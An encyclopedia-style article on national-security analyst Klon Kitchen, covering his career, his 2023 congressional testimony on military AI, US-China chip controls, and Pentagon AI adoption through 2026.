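# Klon Kitchen on artificial intelligence in defense and intelligence

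## Who Klon Kitchen is and where the views are set out

Klon Kitchen is an American national-security analyst and former intelligence officer who studies how new technologies affect war, espionage and statecraft. He argues that the United States should adopt artificial intelligence (AI) quickly across its armed forces and intelligence agencies, in partnership with the private companies that build it. Since February 2023 he has been a managing director at Beacon Global Strategies, a Washington firm that advises companies on politics and national security.

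Kitchen made the argument most fully in testimony to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives on 18 July 2023. The written version, Kitchen's *AI Is a National Security Lifeline* (2023), deals mainly with generative AI, which is AI that produces text, images, code or other content. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are the kind that produces text. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than eight months before the hearing, and Congress was still working out what such systems meant for the Pentagon, the US Department of Defense. (The Trump administration has called it the Department of War since 2025.)

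### From counterterrorism to technology policy

Kitchen spent more than 15 years in the US intelligence community, the agencies that collect and analyze information for the government, including the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The most detailed account of his posts there is *Klon Kitchen*, a biography from George Mason University's National Security Institute. He was the lead analyst on al Qaeda's senior leadership at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon. He was also a senior program assessment officer at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the whole community, and worked on cyber strategy at the National Counterterrorism Center, where the agencies share information about terrorism. He held that center's chair at National Defense University, where he also earned a master's degree in strategy and security studies and a War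 College diploma. His first degree was in biblical studies.

According to Beacon Global Strategies' own profile, *Klon Kitchen*, the work also included covert action. Kitchen deployed to several combat zones and earned a commendation from the head of Joint Special Operations Command.

Neither biography gives years for any of this. Kitchen (2021), in *The Kitchen Sync is on Substack!*, counted more than 20 years of service, which would put the start at around 2000. The George Mason biography places the program assessment job in the Office of the Director of Central Intelligence. Congress abolished the director's position in the reorganization of 2004 and 2005, so Kitchen probably held the job at about that time.

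After working in intelligence, Kitchen became national security adviser to Senator Ben Sasse, a Nebraska Republican. He also ran the staff of a Senate banking subcommittee that handled national security and international trade and finance. During the same period he worked on the creation of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress established in 2018 to devise a strategy for defending the country in cyberspace. Beacon says he played a "pivotal role" in the commission and contributed to its strategy. The National Security Institute's narrower account, that he worked on the commission's creation, fits better with what a Senate aide does.

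Kitchen next went to the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, where he was the first senior fellow for technology, national security and science policy and directed the Center for Technology Policy. His research interests there already included AI, autonomous weapons and intelligence, according to The Bill Walton Show's *Klon Kitchen*. He then moved to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), also on the right. AEI takes no institutional positions, so what he publishes there is his own opinion. By the 2023 hearing, his AEI fellowship was nonresident and his main job was at Beacon.

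### Beacon Global Strategies and the question of interest

Former senior officials of the State Department, the Pentagon and the CIA founded Beacon in 2013. The Intercept, citing Defense News, reported in 2015 that the firm had quickly gained more than a dozen clients, most of them defense contractors. The Intercept's reporters asked Beacon several times who the clients were and what it did for them, but got no answer. Beacon said that it did not lobby, and it had not registered as a lobbying firm. The Intercept responded that registration had come to mean little in Washington because federal law requires it only in narrow circumstances.

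Most of what is known about Beacon's services therefore comes from its own announcements. When it hired Kitchen, Beacon Global Strategies (2023) described its business as global public policy, government procurement and geopolitical risk analysis. Procurement is the buying part of what the Pentagon calls acquisition, the process of setting requirements, signing contracts and buying equipment and software. The firm's Intelligence and Space practice helps private companies deal with government agencies. In January 2026 Beacon Global Strategies (2026) opened a practice on export controls, the rules that require a government license to send certain goods, such as advanced AI chips, abroad. Its senior adviser, Kevin Kurland, had been a high-ranking official in the Commerce Department bureau that administers those rules.

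Beacon hires people who know the buyer. Five months before Kitchen arrived, the firm took on Michael Groen, a retired Marine Corps general who had led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and Glenn Gerstell, a former NSA general counsel (Cooper, 2022, *Michael Groen, Glenn Gerstell, Paul Kilbride Join Advisory Firm Beacon*).

Kitchen leads Beacon's Global Technology Policy Practice. Beacon describes the job as "helping technology leaders anticipate and manage geopolitical risks" and calls him an ally for technology executives. In October 2026, the firm announced that Natalia Cote-Muñoz, who has a background in AI governance, had joined the practice.

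Kitchen's work at Beacon is relevant because some of what he recommends would be good business for the kind of companies it advises. He wants the government to work closely with industry and thinks European regulation of AI is too heavy. In *AI is a national security lifeline*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published a month after the hearing, he praised the White House for obtaining voluntary commitments from AI developers and warned against American regulators who would copy the European model. Many independent scholars said the same, but Kitchen said it while companies were paying his employer for advice on technology policy. There is no public list of clients, so outsiders cannot tell which companies had a stake in which recommendation.

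The hearing did little to reveal Kitchen's connection to Beacon. His written statement carries AEI's name but not Beacon's. According to the printed transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024), the chairman introduced him as a senior fellow at AEI, and nobody mentioned Beacon in the hour and a half that followed. By contrast, another witness, Alexandr Wang, used his opening statement to describe the data services his company sells to the Pentagon, and the chairman remarked that the Pentagon was "a customer of yours". When Wang urged the Pentagon to spend more on preparing data, everyone in the room could take into account that his company does that work.

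In January 2021, the House began requiring witnesses to disclose whether they are a fiduciary (someone legally bound to act for an organization) of any entity with a financial interest in the subject of the hearing, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021). It is less clear how far this rule applies to an executive of an advisory firm, because the financial interest may belong to the firm's clients and not to the firm.

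Kitchen's tie to Beacon is public. Beacon announced his appointment in a press release, and The Dispatch, a news site that published his newsletter, names the post in his author's note. His views also don't always match the interests of technology companies. He told the subcommittee that the United States should further restrict China's access to advanced chips and cloud services, and American firms lose sales to such restrictions. His interest in military AI goes back to his time at Heritage, before Beacon hired him. The tie is a good reason to want outside evidence for his claims about what regulation costs American companies. It matters much less to his views on how analysts should treat a machine's conclusions, where his long service in intelligence is more relevant.

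### Newsletter, articles and appearances

For some years Kitchen's regular outlet was a newsletter, The Kitchen Sync. It began as what he called a conversation among friends and moved to the publishing platform Substack on 8 February 2021. He said its subscribers ranged from curious laypeople to senior policymakers, military and intelligence leaders and company executives. They received a free briefing every Monday, in text and audio. He planned open discussions on Fridays and longer analyses for those who paid. The newsletter also featured podcast interviews. In *Preview*, Kitchen advertised one with Jamil Jaffer, a former White House and Justice Department lawyer, by asking whether private companies should wage cyberwar on the government's behalf.

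In March 2022 the newsletter moved to The Dispatch, a conservative outlet, and was renamed The Current. Kitchen explained in The Dispatch's *An Important Update* that he wrote the newsletter because technology had become decisive in national security but was still hard for most people to follow. That version has since stopped, and The Dispatch's *The Current* is now only an archive. Kitchen later revived the old title on LinkedIn, apparently in late 2023 or 2024, based on the listing in Reletter's *The Kitchen Sync*.

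The National Security Institute keeps a dated list of Kitchen's articles and appearances from June 2023 to July 2024, the period around the hearing. It includes an article in The Messenger on Europe and the technology race with China, an episode of The Dispatch's podcast titled "Part Klon, Part Machine", a television interview about TikTok, and a run of short pieces for AEI. Some of the AEI pieces may be the newsletter under another name. The institute credited an article of 1 April 2024, on the electricity that AI consumes, to The Kitchen Sync in an earlier version of the list and to AEI in the later one.

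The subjects changed over that year. In 2024 Kitchen wrote about energy demand, cloud computing, supply chains, the AI ambitions of the United Arab Emirates and European competition law. Judging by their titles, none of his 2024 articles was about how soldiers or intelligence analysts use AI. The last entry, dated 6 July 2024, is an AEI article in which he argues that the United States must secure its lead over China in AI and cloud computing.

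No piece by Kitchen on military or intelligence AI is known from 2025 or 2026, though the institute's list is incomplete and he may have posted or spoken elsewhere. Beacon's profile shows that he still held the technology post in autumn 2026, but it doesn't show what he now thinks. His known views on these subjects date from 2023, with some additions on China and infrastructure from 2024.

### The hearing of July 2023

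The Subcommittee on Cyber, Information Technologies, and Innovation called Kitchen to testify. It is part of the House Armed Services Committee, which oversees the Pentagon. Its chairman was Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and its senior Democrat was Ro Khanna of California. The members wanted to know what prevents the Pentagon from adopting AI effectively and safely, what part the department should play, and what danger it faces from an adversary's AI, according to NTD's *House Armed Services Committee Hearing on Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield* (2023). Gallagher said AI might make war more destructive, keep soldiers out of harm's way, or escape human control.

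He also forbade acronyms and jargon and limited everyone to five minutes at a time, so Kitchen's spoken answers are short and plain. At the end, Gallagher asked each witness to explain AI to his 96-year-old grandmother. Kitchen said it could make the nation's economy and armed forces strong enough to defend its people, but in the wrong hands it could endanger the same things.

Wang, the first witness, had founded Scale AI in 2016 and was then its chief executive. The company labels and prepares data used to train AI systems, and its customers included the Army, the Air Force and the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon office responsible for data and AI adoption. The CDAO still exists under the department's new name, and Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*, addressed the same subcommittee as head of the CDAO in May 2026. Wang spoke at length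 about the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party, and about how much China spends on military AI.

Haniyeh Mahmoudian was the global AI ethicist at DataRobot, an AI software company, and a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee. In *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist*, Mahmoudian (2023) spoke as an individual and told the members that the military was outside Mahmoudian's expertise. Mahmoudian, too, wanted faster adoption, but with formal processes for managing risk and human oversight of any decision to kill.

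Press coverage makes it easy to confuse the three. C4ISRNET's *Sluggish procurement stalling Pentagon progress on AI, experts say* (2023) opened with the Pentagon's slow buying and attributed the complaint to a panel of experts, but the sentence it quoted was Mahmoudian's. Wang named specific purchasing programs to expand and asked for a central store of military data. Kitchen's written statement does not discuss acquisition, and he gave his advice on adoption in answers to questions.

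The written statement instead covers the economic promise of generative AI, then America's allies, foreign threats, and finally long-term difficulties. The section on allies focuses on interoperability, the ability of allied forces to use their systems and share data together. Kitchen extends the term to regulation. He reasons that private companies build the technology and work across borders, so allies with incompatible rules will end up with incompatible forces. The long-term difficulties he lists include the volume of what AI can find out, the difficulty of seeing how it reaches its conclusions, and the question of when people should defer to it. He also includes lethal autonomy, a weapon's ability to find and attack targets without direct human control, and calls it perhaps the most contentious.

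Kitchen's testimony consists of that statement, a five-minute opening taken from it almost word for word, and the answers he gave before the hearing closed at 10:31 a.m. No member sent the witnesses written questions afterward.

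## The comparison of the United States and China

Until shortly before the hearing, Kitchen was not confident that the United States would hold the advantage in AI. He divided the competition into algorithms, data and hardware. In mid-2022 he would have given the United States the advantage in algorithms and China the advantage in data, and called hardware a "jump ball" that either side could win. By July 2023 he thought generative AI "may be" moving the competition back toward the United States, though the country could still miss the opportunity.

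### Algorithms

In 2023, Kitchen still considered the United States ahead of China in algorithms, and large language models had made that lead more important. Americans had done most of the computer science behind the models, and he believed that the world's best researchers still preferred to work in the United States. William Keating, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether Congress should lower immigration barriers to keep it that way. Kitchen said immigration policy was outside his expertise but that access to foreign talent was essential to national security. Richard McCormick, a Georgia Republican, worried that Chinese students would take what they learned home. Kitchen cited research from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which he said showed that the vast majority stay in the West for their careers.

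Wang was less comfortable. According to the House Armed Services Committee's transcript, he agreed that America attracts the best scientists, but he pointed out that Americans also invented the original techniques of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. China then "quickly raced ahead" with government money. Wang called large language models a jump ball, meaning that either country could take the lead. Kitchen, who answered the same question next, saw an opportunity to "reassert American dominance".

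Events since then favor Kitchen on who leads and Wang on how secure the lead is. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, forecast that new American restrictions might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors, so the gap before the restrictions was presumably smaller.

One likely reason it stayed small is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job notices and government documents on the practice. Its article, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of using American models' output. Reuters added that the practice could undercut American limits on chip sales, because Chinese developers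 can build on what American models can already do.

Kitchen's scorecard treated algorithms as something a country has or lacks. It did not reflect that a company selling access to its best model also gives its rivals some of what the model has learned.

### Data

China's advantage in data came from volume. Its people and businesses produce a "deluge" of digital records, and the Communist Party can access all of them. Kitchen thought this advantage might now matter less because the new models learn largely from the open internet. In his spoken testimony, he also cited the promise of synthetic data, training material that AI systems generate.

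He also hoped that censorship and repression would limit Chinese AI, since they could bias much of the data the Chinese government collects. He did not explain how, but presumably people who fear punishment write what is safe, and models trained on their words reproduce the distortion.

The point about the internet is weaker than it sounds. If anyone can collect the training material, China loses an advantage but the United States does not gain one. Kitchen expected synthetic data to make up for China's larger supply of records, but it has partly worked against that expectation. Through distillation, Chinese developers have trained their models on synthetic data from American models to make up for their smaller supply of chips.

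Wang made a bolder prediction about censorship than Kitchen did, telling the subcommittee that Beijing would probably "squash" much of the technology because large language models are impossible to censor. That did not happen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot was putting out a major release about every six months by 2026. Kitchen's narrower claim is harder to settle, since a model can be excellent at mathematics and code but useless on Chinese politics. Censorship may have harmed the data, but Chinese developers have still stayed within months of the leaders.

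Kitchen conceded part of the argument during the hearing. Khanna asked which data makes AI effective in war and whether China had more of it. Wang replied that data from surveillance of citizens would help very little with military problems, and Kitchen agreed completely. He said "military-generated, well-curated data" would make the difference for anything tactical. He called his own point about the data advantage swinging back "in one sense aspirational", because synthetic data was not good enough yet and would only supplement military data even when it was.

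That concession narrows the verdict considerably. The open internet and synthetic data matter for the commercial economy, while the contest over military data depends on which armed forces record, keep and label more of what their equipment observes. Wang said the Pentagon generated 22 terabytes a day, far more than the PLA, though he gave no figure for the PLA. He also said the Pentagon wasted most of its data, and he called the current contest over military data a jump ball too.

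Kitchen thought foreign students posed a small risk compared with the data that Americans were giving away. He pointed to Chinese purchases from large commercial data stores and to Chinese-owned apps such as TikTok, whose data he said Chinese law opens to the Party.

### Hardware and the chip controls

Kitchen had called hardware a jump ball because Americans design the most advanced chips but factories "deep within China's sphere of influence", mainly in Taiwan, make most of them. He changed this verdict because the Commerce Department had restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and he saw strong bipartisan support for the policy, not because generative AI had made the chips more valuable. The export controls did not change where the chips were made, so a war over Taiwan would still cut off American companies. Kitchen told Gallagher later in the hearing that many key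 points in the supply chain remained exposed in this way.

Kitchen had already supported such controls in The Dispatch's *Friday Brief for 19 November 2021* (2021), an issue of his newsletter. He wrote that limiting China's access to chips designed for AI was the most important thing the West could do to slow China's adoption of advanced AI, because "without this critical hardware, the PLA cannot realize its AI dreams." He also expected a slowing economy to hold China back, and he thought that a PLA dependent on networks and AI would have the same vulnerabilities as the American forces it was copying.

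Gallagher pointed out at the hearing that Chinese companies could still buy the second-most-advanced chips. Wang added that ByteDance (TikTok's owner) and others had reportedly bought billions of dollars' worth that year. Kitchen was relaxed about this because he saw the October rules as a first attempt, which government and industry were now tightening together. He had "high confidence" that they would find the right way forward.

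In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. That May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. This left it unclear which requirements remained in force, and Quartz (2026) described a resulting suspicion that Chinese AI companies might have acquired Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without the required licenses, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, stated in guidance dated 31 May 2026 that subsidiaries of Chinese companies had needed licenses all along.

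Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the US government also loosened its export controls from 15 January 2026. Officials stopped presuming that they would refuse exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200, and instead considered each application on its merits if the exporter met strict conditions. By September 2026, CSET researchers judged smuggling large enough to undermine the controls.

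### Renting what China cannot buy

Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could legally get around the controls by renting time on chips in other countries through cloud services. Kitchen told the subcommittee that "limiting Chinese cloud services would be an excellent next step". He probably meant limiting this rented computing, since he was discussing China's access to chips, though the phrase alone could also mean restricting Chinese cloud companies in foreign markets.

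The United States took that step on 19 November 2026, three years and four months after the hearing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls", which is how Kitchen had presented the idea. A supplier now needs a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if it knows the center will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data center owners also need a license if they take on such customers after the chips arrive.

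Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip at the time of the hearing, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The bureau counts linked data centers as one, which makes it harder for an operator to stay below the limit by spreading a customer's work over several sites. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license.

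Officials will decide on applications case by case, so the rule is not a ban. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose what people see. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a second part of the rule requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid that requirement by filing monthly reports.

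Some of the political consensus Kitchen relied on does exist. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* that the House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access and that senators were seeking tougher measures. The reversals came mostly from the executive branch.

Early signs suggest that the rule will hurt Chinese developers. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) describes a delay to GLM-5.5, the next flagship model of the Chinese developer Z.AI, and attributes the trouble to both the rule and new technical barriers that OpenAI and Anthropic have put up against distillation.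 Because the two measures arrived together, nobody can yet say how much each contributes.

If losing foreign data centers would double Moonshot's development time, as the company forecasts, then much of its progress over the previous three years depended on computing that the earlier controls had left accessible. Kitchen was right that chips constrain Chinese AI, but he was too optimistic about how soon Washington would close the ways around that constraint.

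### Open models and what the PLA buys

Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked the witnesses how AI would spread compared with nuclear weapons, which only a few countries have managed to build. Kitchen expected AI to matter as much strategically. But private companies develop it for commercial use, and much of the work is open source, so anyone can download and adapt it. He called the result "instant proliferation". The underlying capability would be available to everyone, including criminals who would use it for cyberattacks, and countries would differ in the applications they built. He thought its military data gave the United States a potential advantage in building these applications.

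This answer fits awkwardly with his opening statement. If everyone has the underlying models, a lead in algorithms is worth less than his three-part score implies. Chip controls can slow the training of new models and limit how many copies a country can run, but they cannot withdraw a model that is already public. Wang's example of an open model, Falcon 40B, came from the United Arab Emirates, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have since released powerful ones. A lead of nine months or less is also shorter than the time most armed forces need to put new equipment into service. A country slightly behind in research can still be ahead in military use, so Kitchen's answer to Kim is a better guide to military power than his three-part score.

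Kitchen had been following Chinese military uses of AI since at least November 2021, when his newsletter discussed a CSET study of 343 AI-related equipment contracts. The contracts came from more than 66,000 purchasing records that the PLA and state-owned companies published in 2020. The PLA was buying AI mainly for intelligence analysis, predictive maintenance, information warfare, and navigation and target recognition in autonomous systems. Of 273 known suppliers, only 22 were under US sanctions or similar restrictions. Kitchen called that "inexcusable" and wanted the US government to scrutinize both American investment in such companies and exports much more closely.

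In the same study, CSET estimated that the PLA's investment in AI in 2020 was roughly equal to the US military's. At the 2023 hearing, Wang told the subcommittee that China was investing three times as much as the United States in military AI, and Khanna said it was spending almost ten times as much as a share of its military budget. Those two figures are compatible if China's military budget is about a third of America's, but both are far from CSET's estimate. Kitchen used neither figure. Since neither government publishes full accounts of such spending, the safer conclusion is that the PLA is investing heavily, but nobody outside knows how much.

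More recent CSET studies show more clearly what the money is for. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined thousands of requests for proposals the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA wanted AI to improve sensors, combine data from many sources, and help commanders decide faster, including about what to target. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, articles based on the same line of research also mention drone swarms, ship tracking and deepfake tools. The emphasis on collecting and combining data suggests that the PLA shares the view Kitchen and Wang put to Khanna about what decides military uses.

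The number of suppliers has grown too. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) studied 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts from the same two years and counted 1,560 organizations that had won at least one. Army Recognition's *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US* reported that companies other than the traditional state-owned firms and research institutes won 764 contracts. In 2021 Kitchen complained that Washington had restricted too few of the PLA's suppliers. With more than a thousand suppliers, many selling mostly to civilians, restricting them one at a time seems unlikely to work, and limiting the chips themselves seems better.

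All these contracts and requests date from after the first chip controls, so the controls did not stop the PLA from trying to get this equipment. The documents show what officers wanted and ordered, but not whether the PLA received it or whether it works. Kitchen's claim that the PLA cannot realize its ambitions without advanced chips is therefore still unsettled. It is more plausible for large systems that support command decisions than for a drone that has to recognize a ship, because the drone can run on much simpler hardware.

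Kitchen discussed the rivalry again in a 2024 podcast interview, covering China's growing defense industry and the benefits and dangers of competition in AI. This was a broader range of topics than in 2021, when he wrote mostly about purchases and chips.

### Paying for a stronger military

The "lifeline" in the title of Kitchen's testimony is economic as well as military. He argued that the United States had for years spent too little on its armed forces to meet the demands it placed on them, and that its arms industry was struggling to keep up with the war in Ukraine. He said generative AI could produce economic growth, which could pay for a "properly resourced" national security system.

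To show how large the gain might be, Kitchen cited an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that generative AI could add the equivalent of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the global economy, or about twice that including the effect of building it into existing software. He did not estimate how much of this would reach the Pentagon.

The assumptions in this rough calculation are illustrative round numbers and are not Kitchen's. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so suppose it receives a quarter of the gain, or $650 billion to $1.1 trillion a year. If it continues to spend about 3 percent of its national income on defense, the military would get an extra $20 billion to $33 billion a year, an increase of 2 or 3 percent on a budget near $1 trillion. With McKinsey's doubled estimate, the increase would be 4 to 7 percent.

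That money would be useful, but it would hardly transform the armed forces. Congress could provide as much now by raising defense spending from 3 percent of national income to 3.2 percent. The argument is stronger if AI adds much more than McKinsey expected, which is possible because McKinsey estimated the effect of 2023's technology and today's systems can do far more.

Kitchen's argument also depends on what Congress does with the proceeds. He wanted AI to help the country get its "economic house in order" as well as to fund the military, but money used to reduce the deficit cannot also be spent on weapons. McKinsey's growth figure is for the whole world, so China would gain as well, and its leaders could spend a larger share of their gain on the PLA. For AI to shift the military balance in America's favor, the American economy would have to benefit more than the Chinese one, or the United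 States would have to turn the benefit into military strength more efficiently.

Timing is also a problem. Kitchen quoted McKinsey's projection that half of today's work activities could be automated between 2030 and 2060, with 2045 as the midpoint. Progress since 2023 has been fast enough that this may happen sooner. But even if the money arrives early, the factories and weapons stocks that Kitchen saw were short in Ukraine take years to build after Congress has paid for them.

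## Bringing AI into the Pentagon

Kitchen's main advice to Congress on military AI was to treat its difficulties as "challenges that have to be managed, not solved." The House Armed Services Committee's transcript shows him answering Patrick Ryan, a New York Democrat, who had asked whether the Pentagon could fix its handling of data from the top down. Kitchen said that a government that held out for a perfect solution would miss its opportunity. He said that guardrails mattered and that working carefully was part of doing the job well, but that care could not become a precondition for starting.

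### Safeguards and speed

Wang proposed that officials check every AI system against the Pentagon's existing ethical principles as "a standard part of the procurement process". Those principles call for systems to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. His company stood to gain, since it was building a platform to evaluate large language models. In a written answer after the hearing, he described the scheme as "risk-based", which suggests a lighter test for scheduling software than for a weapon.

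Mahmoudian put more weight on governance, the formal processes for managing risk, and wanted the amount of human oversight to depend on the danger. An AI that recommends films can act alone, because a bad recommendation does little harm, but an AI should not make a lethal decision. Matt Gaetz, a Florida Republican, suggested that so much oversight would limit how widely the military could use AI. Mahmoudian thought it would allow wider use, because once an organization has worked out its process, it can apply it to each new use. Mahmoudian also wanted research on safety to run in parallel with research on capability.

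All three witnesses wanted faster adoption, and none proposed dropping safeguards. They differed over what to do when a system is ready but its safeguard is not. Wang's scheme would delay the purchase. Mahmoudian would decide based on how much damage the system could do. Kitchen would start adopting the system, but he did not tell the members which risks are serious enough to justify stopping.

Kitchen's written statement calls for checks and for clear limits on what AI may do without human intervention, but it leaves open whether these must exist before a system enters service. That omission is the weakness of his advice, because a strike on the wrong building can't be corrected the way a mistake in a software-drafted memo can.

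Kitchen was stricter with companies than with the Pentagon. In *AI and National Security*, an undated essay for executives published by the technology services company Kyndryl, he told them to make security a core consideration "from the outset of any AI project", protect training data and test models against attack. This is compatible with his advice to the Pentagon if safeguards start with a project rather than before it. Still, he asked businesses to have some safeguards in place on the first day, which he never asked of the Pentagon.

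### Logistics first

Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, asked the witnesses what kept them up at night about military AI. Kitchen answered, "a simply more effective and efficient enemy." He quoted a line he credited to General Pershing, "Infantry wins battles, but logistics wins wars," and said he expected AI to change supply chains, logistics and back-office work before much else.

He admitted that this could sound innocuous. Slotkin disagreed, having watched what she called the "buffoonery" of the Russian military in Ukraine. An army that can predict which parts will fail, and get fuel and ammunition to the right place, keeps more of its existing equipment in the fight. Wang added that transporting fuel and other supplies had been one of the largest causes of casualties, which driverless trucks could reduce. But he also reminded Slotkin that the PLA was investing in drone swarms and radar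 jamming, so he was less inclined to treat logistics as most important.

Kitchen had ranked the dangers differently in his opening statement that morning, when he said the most acute risks were misinformation and cyberattacks. His answer probably changed because Slotkin asked specifically about military use.

His forecast of what would come first has held up only in part. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces a court order stating that the Pentagon began using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, "in connection with various military operations" in 2024. The Pentagon did not give its general workforce a comparable platform until December 2025. Some operations therefore used AI before most Pentagon employees had it, though Claude's work in those operations may have included planning and supply. Kitchen's forecast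 was more accurate when measured by the number of people involved, because the widest deployment so far is for office work.

### Obstacles to buying

Kitchen said almost nothing about acquisition in his spoken answers or his written statement. Keating asked Mahmoudian and Wang how Congress might change procurement for AI. Mahmoudian blamed long evaluations and recommended standard ones. Wang recommended expanding Tradewinds, a fast purchasing program at the CDAO, and the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Keating asked for detailed suggestions in writing, and the printed record contains one sentence from Wang promising to work with Keating's office. Nick LaLota, a New York Republican, asked how the Pentagon could adopt AI faster. Kitchen answered after Wang and spoke about the strategic opportunity, but proposed no specific measure.

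In The Dispatch's *Friday Brief for 22 October 2021* (2021), Kitchen discussed a CSET study of the world's 50 largest defense companies. The study found that few of them bought private AI companies or invested significantly in them between 2013 and 2020. Kitchen found this odd because he saw problems with the other ways to get AI. Building it in-house is expensive and means competing for staff with the richest technology companies. Research partnerships with universities and institutes can be slow and do not always produce something with broad commercial use.

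Buying or investing in an AI company, by contrast, brings expertise, staff and products together. Kitchen thought it could also serve as a "bridge" between the private sector and the government. A small software company that has never sold to the Pentagon could reach it through an owner or investor that regularly does. He noted that defense companies with their own venture capital arm were far more likely to invest in AI, which suggests a remedy, though he did not state one explicitly.

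He also included the main objection to his own worry, which came from CSET. A defense company that buys no AI firms may still be hiring them as subcontractors or developing the technology itself. Its managers may think AI is too immature to build into weapons, or its shareholders may dislike the risk. The investment figures therefore don't measure how much AI the companies had.

The same issue describes an obstacle the Pentagon created by frequently requiring suppliers to hand over the rights to their intellectual property. This deters a company that sells driving software to many civilian buyers, for example, because it would be giving up the rights to the product it sells to everyone else. Kitchen praised the Army for handling its experimental robotic tanks differently. The Army controlled the interfaces, the standards by which components exchange data, and left the contents of each component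 to its maker. Officials could then replace one supplier's component with another's without redesigning the vehicle. Kitchen thought this would let the government "ride the commercial wave" as the technology improved.

Since then, the Pentagon has moved in the direction Kitchen favored, though largely without using older defense companies as a bridge to AI developers. In January 2025 the Defense Innovation Board's *Scaling Nontraditional Defense Innovation* urged the Pentagon to keep using its established contractors while "rapidly accelerating entry for nontraditional vendors". Later that year the Pentagon went directly to the AI developers. The Stimson Center's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* puts the value of contracts with four of them at up to $800 million. If a developer can sell directly to the Pentagon, it matters much less whether an older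 defense company wants to buy it.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a "commercial-first" acquisition system. He said the department would deal only with companies that put speed and volume "above all else", according to GovCIO's *‘Speed to Capability’*. Officials in charge of groups of programs will serve for at least four years, and their pay will depend on delivering on time, Steptoe's *The Pentagon Is Overhauling the Defense Acquisitions Process* reported. Scorecards can also give credit for bringing in companies from outside the defense industry. These incentives address the delay that Mahmoudian complained of. They do less for Wang's tests, because an official whose pay depends on the schedule has a reason to keep testing short.

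### GenAI.mil

The clearest measure of adoption is GenAI.mil, the platform the Pentagon launched in December 2025 to give its staff commercial AI models. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that officials meant it for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. That figure is how many people the Pentagon wants to reach, not how many use the platform, so it shows how widely officials have offered AI but very little about how much work has changed.

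Google's Gemini came first. Officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would soon follow, but ChatGPT and Grok did not arrive until 31 August 2026, almost nine months later, and Claude never did. The Pentagon's version of ChatGPT supports planning, policy, logistics and administration, and staff can use it to set up repeatable tasks such as filling out travel forms. This closely matches the back-office capacity Kitchen described to Slotkin.

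Security is one obstacle to adoption. The models on GenAI.mil have clearance for sensitive but unclassified data, so an officer cannot paste a secret plan into them. The Pentagon's classification habits add to the difficulty. Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, described an October memo that blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" and presented AI as a solution. Reliability also limits adoption, because the models still produce convincing text that is sometimes wrong, and someone has to check it. Claude was absent because the Pentagon and Anthropic could not agree on what the military might do with it.

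### The dispute with Anthropic

Kitchen's advice on industry starts from the premise that private companies lead the development of AI. In his written testimony, he said their expertise and resources let them shape where the technology goes. In the essay for executives, he called the private sector "the front line" and urged companies to build formal relationships with the Pentagon. He said those that aligned with national priorities would have an advantage in winning federal contracts. The premise is sound, and the Pentagon seems to share it. Steptoe reported that commercial firms lead in 11 of the 14 technologies the department considers critical.

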